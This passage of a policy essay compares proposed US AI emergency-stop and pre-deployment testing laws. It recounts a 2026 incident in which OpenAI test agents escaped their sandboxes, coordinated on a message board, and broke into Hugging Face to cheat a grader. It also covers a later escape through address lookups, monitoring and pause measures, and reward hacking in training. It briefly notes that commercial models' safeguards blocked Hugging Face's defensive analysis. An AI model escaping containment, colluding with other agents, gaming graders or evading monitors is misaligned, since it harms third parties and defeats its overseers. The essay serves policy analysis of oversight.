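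Congress could fix most of this with two amendments. The first would require verifiers to examine every new model from a very large developer before launch. The second would automatically pause the launch for ten days after a referral, though the secretary could end the pause earlier by explaining why in writing. A false alarm would delay the developer by at most ten days, and an official would have to sign a statement to ignore a warning.

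### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act would do nothing in this example, because it applies only after something has gone wrong:

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Systems that took over $100 million of computing power, from companies earning at least $500 million a year from them |
| Trigger | An imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already happened |
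| Who decides | The commerce secretary | The homeland security secretary, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence |
| Duration | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | No limit |
| Review | A hearing within the department, then a district court once the order is final | A petition within 48 hours, and an appeals court within 60 days |
| Maximum fine for defying an order | $10 million a day | $20 million a day |

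An incident could qualify if a system resists shutdown, hides its actions from monitors or pursues goals nobody gave it. Unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or costs at least $100 million would also qualify. These harm thresholds are much lower than the FRONTIER Act's, which makes sense for a power that officials use after the facts are known.

The bill's most useful part would require developers to have the technical means to stop a system from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut it down completely. The homeland security secretary would also have to consider requiring milder options, such as slowing a system, disabling one ability or moving customers to an earlier version. A power to stop a model is of little use if nobody has practised using it, and a working fallback would protect customers who depend on the model.

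*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) claims that the bill addresses both the restriction of Fable 5 and the OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face, but it is doubtful that the bill's wording covers either. Fable 5 caused no reported harm and was not pursuing a goal of its own. OpenAI's model escaped from a test, and the bill excludes what happens during structured testing. A court might decide that the test ended when the model got out, but the drafters should settle that question in the bill.

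The shutdown duty could also reopen the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The bill has no exception for copies of a model that the government runs on its own systems. Read literally, it might require Anthropic to keep a way to shut down Claude inside military networks, which is what Pentagon officials said they feared. Exempting those copies and giving the government sole control of their off switch would solve the problem.

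Fines have a limited effect on very large companies. A developer with $60 billion in annual revenue takes in about $164 million a day, so it could pay a fine of $20 million a day for a while. The FRONTIER Act sets lower fines but adds up to ten years in prison for anyone who wilfully breaks an order, which is likely to worry executives more.

### Mandatory testing before deployment

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill covers how officials would learn about a danger before launch, which the other two leave open. Developers would have to give the Energy Department information about their products before deploying them, according to the Office of Sen. Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025). Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* reports that the department would have 90 days to set up a testing programme,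 and that developers that did not comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* contrasts this compulsory programme with the voluntary commitments that preceded it.

The Energy Department is a reasonable choice because its national laboratories already do classified work on nuclear and biological threats. But the bill only requires developers to take part in the tests, so a company could get an alarming result and launch the model anyway. The FRONTIER Act creates a power to stop a model but doesn't ensure that anyone tests it first. A law that combined the two would be better than either alone.

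### Drugs, aircraft and product recalls

American regulators of other products give different answers about who has to prove what:

| | Burden of proof | Time limits | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | The company shows that the drug is safe and effective before selling it | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) aims to decide within ten months of accepting a standard application | A hearing, then a federal appeals court |
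| New airliner | The manufacturer shows that the design meets detailed standards | None for the regulator, but an application normally expires after five years | For an emergency suspension, an independent board |
| Recall of a consumer product | The safety commission shows that a product already on sale is a substantial hazard | The company must report a possible hazard within 24 hours, but a forced recall has no deadline | A hearing, then the courts |
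| Section 8 order | The commerce secretary shows an imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days, then 90 | A hearing within the department, then the courts |

Drug approval would be a poor template for regulating AI. A trial can measure whether a drug works for its stated use, but a frontier model has millions of uses, and no developer could prove that all of them are safe. A ten-month wait for approval would also be longer than the time between many model releases.

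Product recall puts the burden of proof on the government, which is fairer to the company but very slow if the company resists. It works mostly because companies agree to recall their products. With AI, officials would also struggle to prove everything, because the developer holds most of the evidence. The burden could instead shift during the process, so that each side proves what it can best investigate. The government would first have to show credible evidence that the model has a dangerous ability, and the developer would then have to show that its safeguards work.

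Aviation offers the best example of fast review. When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) suspends a certificate in an emergency, the order takes effect immediately. The holder can ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to review whether there really is an emergency. The board has five days to answer and about 60 to decide the whole appeal. A similarly fast and independent review would suit section 8 much better than a hearing run by the secretary's own staff.

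Aviation also shows the risk of a regulator delegating its work. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people, and the FAA grounded the plane three days after the second crash. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would be more independent than a company's own employees, but officials would still need enough expertise to notice when a verifier was wrong.

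The FDA's emergency power shows that a strong power can be rarely used. The health secretary can suspend a drug's approval immediately if it is an imminent hazard, and must then offer a prompt hearing. The secretary used this power in 1977 against phenformin, a diabetes drug linked to fatal side effects, and it has hardly been used since. Companies usually withdraw a dangerous drug themselves when they know the government could force them to.

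### Regulating companies or models

In 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan argued for regulating large developers instead of particular models. Their case has become more convincing since then, because several of this year's worst incidents happened inside companies during testing. Careful staff, secure computers and honest reporting protect the public from all of a company's models, including those it never releases. A company's spending is also easier to measure than a model's abilities, and it remains a useful measure when training methods change.

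A small company can still build a dangerous model, for instance by training a cheap one on the answers of an expensive one. Officials also cannot sensibly stop a whole company because one of its products can help make a virus. The FRONTIER Act mostly gets this right by using company size to decide who needs a framework, an auditor and a verifier, and by aiming emergency orders at particular models. It would be better if section 8 covered any model with the dangerous ability, whatever its size. This would affect few developers, since an order would still require evidence of an imminent catastrophe.

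### Innovation, competition and politics

In the earlier invented example, delay costs $200 million a month, so a 45-day order would cost about $300 million. If the feared catastrophe would cost $50 billion, the order is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.6 percentage points. A credible finding about a biological weapon could easily meet that test, but a jailbreak that adds almost nothing to existing tools could not. Section 8 limits the cost by allowing narrow orders and making them expire.

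Safety rules can also help big companies by burdening their rivals. The FRONTIER Act reduces this danger by placing its most expensive duties on companies that have spent at least $10 billion. But the bill would also benefit large developers by stopping states from making their own rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, auditing and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law, SB 315, as targets. The bill would probably also displace two laws that California passed in September, which, according to Lau and colleagues, create state systems to certify AI evaluators and register auditors.

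A single national standard is reasonable if it is at least as strict as the state rules it replaces, and in several respects the bill's standard is. For example, developers would have to report most serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. But the state rules would end as soon as the bill became law, while large developers would have up to a year to publish a federal framework, and verification would start even later. Congress should keep the state rules in force until the federal ones begin to apply.

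Political favouritism is a harder problem. The president can dismiss the commerce secretary, who appoints the under secretary who is supposed to give expert advice. The written reasons, the hearing and the notice to Congress would make it risky for a secretary to punish a company without evidence, but they would do much less to stop a secretary from protecting a friendly company, because ignoring a referral leaves no public record. Giving the decision to a commission with members from both parties would help, though a commission might take longer to act. A simpler remedy is to send every referral to Congress and the secretary at the same time, so that committee members could ask why the secretary had not acted.

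The government would publish final orders with sensitive parts removed, but it would not have to publish provisional ones, so the public might never learn why a model was 45 days late. Officials have good reason to hide how a model helps with a weapon, but that doesn't justify hiding an order's existence, its dates or the type of danger, which customers need to know to plan.

### Free speech and prior restraint

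An order that forbids people to publish something is a prior restraint, and American courts are more suspicious of prior restraints than of punishment after publication. In 1971, the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying the restraint. In 1979, a federal judge temporarily blocked a magazine article about how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

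It is unclear how far this rule protects AI models. A model produces text, and its users have a right to receive information. In 1999, a federal appeals panel held that the government's licensing rules for encryption software were a prior restraint on a professor who wanted to publish his source code, although the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. A developer that wants to publish a model's weights could make a similar argument. The government would reply that it is restricting what the model can do, regardless of any opinions in its output. That reply is fairly strong if the model can break into hospital computer systems, but it would be very weak if officials restricted a model because they considered it too persuasive about immigration.

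The FRONTIER Act is therefore strongest where it deals with weapons and cyberattacks. Its main weakness is the delay before a judge can act. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly, bear the burden of proof and get a prompt ruling from a court. Section 8 would generally prevent courts from reviewing a provisional order for up to 45 days. If the secretary let the order lapse without making it final, a court might never review it, much as no court ruled on the restriction of Fable 5. The bill allows claims that the section itself is unconstitutional, but it does not clearly allow a claim that a particular order violates free speech.

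Congress could remove much of this legal risk by letting a developer challenge a provisional order directly in the federal court in Washington, which would have to rule within ten days. The order would stay in force until then, and the judge could see secret evidence in private. In the invented case, a developer that sued as soon as it received the order would have a ruling by day 18, whereas under the bill as written it could not ask for one until day 50.

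## What can be done about models that release review misses?

Even a well-drafted power to stop a release does not address harm that a model causes while its developer is still testing it. It also cannot recall an open-weight model that is already public, or stop a developer in another country from publishing one.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. (An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task by itself.) OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws, so it ran them with reduced safeguards. The agents worked in isolated virtual computers (sandboxes) that had no direct internet access but could fetch software through an internal package service, which was connected to the internet.

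The main events, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Hugging Face's own account, were:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent left a note for other agents on the package service |
| 26 May | An agent reached the internet through the service |
| Late May | An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity |
| 4–8 July | Heavy agent activity crashed the service, staff rebuilt it, and agents soon set up a new message board on it |
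| 10–12 July | Agents found Hugging Face login credentials exposed online, then used unknown flaws to take over some of its servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI system of unknown origin had broken in |
| 19–20 July | A security alert led OpenAI to the agents, and it connected them to the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role |

The agents were trying to cheat on the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Some agents already had the answer they needed but continued the attack because they had read online that the grader would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this.

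An independent METR investigation found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Some agents read a message board and declined to take part, so a tester who watched only a few of them might have concluded that the model behaved well.

The damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but that there was no sign of tampering with public models or datasets. The agents also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, though OpenAI says this did not affect customer data. An intruder who wanted to do harm could have done much more damage, since many other companies use software and models from Hugging Face.

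No review before release would have caught this. OpenAI (2026) said in an update to its first disclosure that the main model was a research prototype it had never intended to release.

OpenAI had other chances to catch it. An agent first reached the internet 46 days before the agents took over Hugging Face's servers, but the staff who handled the July crash did not know the significance of what their colleagues had seen in May. OpenAI had also not applied its monitoring of models' reasoning to these tests. It later calculated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion several days before OpenAI did.

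### Tests can cause harm too

Testers need a version of the model without safeguards, which is also the version most likely to do harm during a test. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran them with ChatGPT's instructions and software. But a test run that way would reveal less about what an attacker could get from the model. Strong isolation and constant monitoring therefore have to replace the missing safeguards.

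Other testers have had similar trouble. Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. They had not escaped, since staff had mistakenly given them internet access, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by models in its hacking tests, most of them by Mythos 5. They included attempts to create fake identities and insert malicious code into an open-source project, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). A law that requires more testing should therefore also set security standards for testers, including government ones.

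### OpenAI's two pauses

After the break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) dates the pause to late July, but OpenAI did not announce it until 18 August. OpenAI also said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its largest planned training run was still on hold.

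It also extended its monitoring to all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools. The monitoring takes roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it covers. When staff receive one of the most serious alerts, they are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

OpenAI also had reason to be cautious because it thought its next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, at which its 2025 framework requires safeguards during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed this on 1 September.

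The new controls failed less than five weeks after the company announced them. On 20 September, an agent in training used the system that looks up internet addresses to send questions to a public chatbot. Monitoring software caught this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the work took two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. Detection was much faster than in July, when it took more than a week. But if the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, staff exceeded the limit by about two hours.

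OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October. Kahn is clearly right to see the second escape as a sign that the August measures were insufficient. Still, the pauses, like the delay of GPT-5.6, did not take away any service that customers relied on. They mostly affected OpenAI itself, by delaying its research.

But the pauses were voluntary, and no American law would have let officials order them. After the second pause, President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Associated Press). A company that expects its rivals to keep training has a reason to keep its own pauses short.

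### Review during training and staff use

On 18 November, the company published new rules in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model now has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before it moves from staff use to release. 日本時事新聞 describes the stages:

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated computers without internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
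| Staff use | The internet, the company's source code and its internal messages | The model's training, filters and monitoring |
| Release | Whatever customers connect it to | The model's training, filters and investigation of misuse |

At OpenAI, a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order during research. Before staff can use the model in their ordinary work, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around restrictions and how easy it is to monitor. The company regards staff use as much riskier than research, because the model can then act directly on the systems used to build and run its products.

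OpenAI's earlier rules mostly covered release. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers internal use of models only in some cases. But some dangers first appear when staff use a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on one task for a long time, which failed in ways that pre-release tests had not captured. OpenAI paused staff access and used the failures to write new tests.

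There are good reasons to start even earlier, during training. In a training run that contributed to the model behind the July break-in, agents increasingly probed the system around them and sent each other unauthorised messages. Training rewarded some of this cheating, which may have made the model more likely to cheat later. A developer that notices such a trend halfway through can correct the rewards, but may have to retrain the model if it notices only at the end. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should be required to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

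A full nine-week assessment every few weeks would be impractical, but a reviewer could check the isolation before a run begins, look at the monitoring records at intervals, and do a longer assessment before staff use the model. Most of the evidence for these reviews would already exist.

Companies could fairly object that outside reviewers would see valuable secrets and slow mostly harmless research. A government could partly answer this objection by reviewing only developers whose earlier models have crossed a threshold for hacking or biological weapons. The reviews would also have to be frequent. The verifiers in the FRONTIER Act could examine internal models but might report only every six months, while OpenAI discovered the agents less than ten weeks after the first message on the package service.

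OpenAI's reviews remain internal, and the company can change the rules whenever it likes.

### Open-weight models

Officials can clear a closed model partly because its safeguards are strong. Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out that this does not work for an open-weight model, because attackers can remove its safeguards. An assessor therefore has to judge the model as if it had no safeguards, and allow for improvements that users make later.

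Perhaps few powerful models would pass such a test. Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry that security agencies will easily persuade politicians to ban open models if the government has no way to assess them. They want CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, to develop tests for open models now, so that a ban is not the default.

A ban would hurt defenders too. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with leading commercial models, their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender studying attack commands from an attacker. The company ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers instead. It analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days, and the stolen credentials in those records never left its systems. Approving trusted defenders in advance could solve part of this problem, and OpenAI has since added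 Hugging Face to its programme for them, but a company attacked on a weekend before it has approval may not have time to apply.

### What a six-month lag means for a one-month delay

Restricting a closed model protects defenders only until attackers can get a similar model elsewhere. In 2025, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind closed models in hacking tests, and the gap has narrowed since, so defenders probably have slightly less than six months.

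Weaker models already match stronger ones on some tasks. Kimi K2.7, for example, could do what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do. In the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced an exploit although it was less capable than the main model. The agents also achieved more by sharing discoveries than any would have alone, so an attacker might partly make up for a cheaper model's weakness by running many copies with good software to coordinate them. But these examples cover only particular tasks, and they do not show that a cheap model could have found the way into Hugging Face by itself.

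In the earlier invented example, a hospital device is safe 42 weeks after defenders start looking for flaws. Suppose a company finishes a model in week 0 and an open-weight equivalent follows six months later. If rivals work independently, their version arrives in week 26 even if the company delays its release. If they need to learn from the released model, for instance by training on its answers, a four-week delay pushes their version back to week 30.

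| The company's choice | Device patched | Weeks exposed if rivals work independently | Weeks exposed if rivals learn from the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release at once | Week 42 | 16 | 16 |
| Wait four weeks but give defenders access | Week 42 | 16 | 12 |
| Wait four weeks and give nobody access | Week 46 | 20 | 16 |

The delay reduces exposure by four weeks at best. If no defender uses the model in the meantime, the delay gains nothing and may add four weeks. The table doesn't include attacks that use the closed model itself, which a delay would also postpone. That could matter a lot if the model's safeguards were weak.

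### Foreign developers

A government can keep a foreign company's service out of its own market, but it cannot stop people elsewhere from using the model or publishing its weights. In September, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information about AI dangers, according to Condon. A warning from Beijing about a dangerous open-weight model could be very useful, but it would not give the United States the right to delay the model's release.

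The United States has more influence over how quickly foreign developers catch up. Leicht and Phillips-Robins suggest barring large exports of chips to places where Chinese developers are likely to use them, or limiting total chip exports to non-allied countries. The government would have to impose such limits early, because it cannot take back chips that have already been exported. The limits might also accomplish little if critics are right that electricity now constrains AI development more than chips do. They would only slow foreign developers down, so defenders would still have to use the extra time well.

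### Preparing for models that nobody can stop

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, looks at what people can do once a capability has spread. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of availability. Adaptive measures avoid harmful use, defend against it, or remedy the damage. To protect a hospital from hackers, for example, the police could arrest criminal gangs, and the hospital could patch its machines and keep backups to restore its records after an attack. The paper proposes a repeated cycle in which people identify a risk, respond to it and check whether the response worked.

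**Faster patching** may be the most valuable measure against hacking. If the hospital in the example installed patches in 13 weeks instead of 26, the device would be safe in week 29 and exposed for only three weeks. That gain is far larger than any in the table, and faster patching also protects against attackers who use no AI. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window" and urges governments to strengthen defences before attackers have equally good models. OpenAI has a commercial interest because it sells tools for this work, but it is right that software maintenance is underfunded.

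**DNA synthesis screening** makes it harder to get the materials for a biological attack. Companies that make DNA to order compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. Screening works regardless of which AI model the customer used. But an attacker could look for a supplier that does not screen, split an order between several suppliers, or alter a sequence so that the software does not recognise it. Screening therefore needs to be mandatory and regularly tested.

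**Outbreak surveillance**, such as testing sewage and hospital patients for unusual pathogens, cannot prevent an attack but can reduce its effects. If infections double every three days, detecting an outbreak 15 days earlier could reduce the number of cases at detection from 3,200 to 100, when doctors might still be able to trace and isolate everyone infected. Surveillance helps less if people spread the disease before they have symptoms, or if health officials lack the authority or staff to act on the warning.

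**Incident reporting** would help companies learn from each other's failures. METR wants AI companies to log cases of misbehaviour systematically and let independent researchers investigate or review the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Any OpenAI employee can now propose that the company disclose an incident, but senior staff make the decision when there is disagreement. A legal duty to report would be more reliable, but it would have to cover tests, which the duty in the AI Kill Switch Act does not. Reports should also cover near misses, since the most useful warning in the Hugging Face case came in May, before anyone outside OpenAI was harmed.

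**Public technical staff** make every other measure work better, because someone in government has to understand the reports and decide what to do. Leicht and Phillips-Robins consider CAISI the government's deepest source of AI expertise and want it to grow. They expect intelligence and military agencies to take over if civilian ones cannot cope. Those agencies have expertise, but they tend towards secrecy and have little experience of regulating domestic companies.

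### Overreaction or no options

Leicht and Phillips-Robins think an unprepared government will fail in one of two ways. It may overreact because a crackdown is the only tool it has, as they think it did with Mythos and Fable. Or it may be unable to act because the model is already public or the chips are already abroad. They also warn of "governance by streetlight", in which officials deal with whatever they hear about and miss what developers hide. The events of June support the first half of this warning fairly well. The second half is harder to test, but officials had no power over OpenAI's training in July, which suggests that it is realistic.

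Winter and Bullock's plan, which they call radical optionality, is to build institutions and flexible legal powers before anyone needs them. It is meant to avoid both failures. They argue for starting early because such institutions take years to build and governments are bad at predicting technology. For example, Congress passed a law on home taping in 1992 that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. Governments' poor record of prediction is a good argument against detailed rules for models that do not exist yet, but a weaker one against anticipatory governance in Guston's sense, which does not rely on prediction.

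Winter and Bullock would spend "an almost unlimited amount" of money and effort on preparation. They reason that even a 5% chance of helping would justify the cost, given how much AI could change the world. That reasoning would support nearly any plausible programme, so it does not help a government choose between more testers and more sewage monitoring, which compete for some of the same scarce experts. A government that keeps its options open by waiting for clear evidence may also lose some of them, because a legal power to restrict a model is useless against weights that people have already downloaded.

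Societal adaptation addresses the models that release review misses because it still works after a model has spread. But officials cannot use it to learn what the next model can do, which is the information Winter and Bullock most want them to have. The approaches complement each other because good testers would help a government decide which defences to strengthen first, and strong defences would give it less reason to panic.

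### Could resilience replace release controls?

Some sceptics would go further and rely on resilience instead of restricting models. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that keeping powerful models in a few hands is hard to enforce and creates single points of failure. They add that harmful requests to a model often look like harmless ones. A persuasive email could be for marketing or for fraud, so the recipient's email filter is a better place to stop the fraud. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, likewise called for "broad access to AI for every defender" after the attack on his company.

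The argument is persuasive for most hacking. A patch protects a hospital from an American model, a Chinese model and a human hacker, while a restriction on one company's model protects it from only one of these. Restrictions also kept Hugging Face from using the best tools when it needed them. But defenders need time to patch, and a short restriction can give them some if they have access to the model meanwhile.

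The argument is much weaker for biology. Human bodies can't be patched like software, and Leicht and Phillips-Robins consider perfect resilience to pathogens nearly impossible. Partial resilience also leaves a serious risk, because one successful attack could be catastrophic. Suppose ten groups would attempt an attack if a capable model were freely available, and screening and policing would stop eight. Two attacks would still succeed. If controls on the model also kept half of the groups from getting useful help, the number would fall to one. That difference would hardly matter if the attacks stole passwords, but it could save millions of lives if they caused pandemics.

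If open-weight models were only six months behind the frontier, release controls could not work for long in biology either. Six months might be enough to buy masks and extend DNA screening to more suppliers, but it would not be enough to develop a vaccine.
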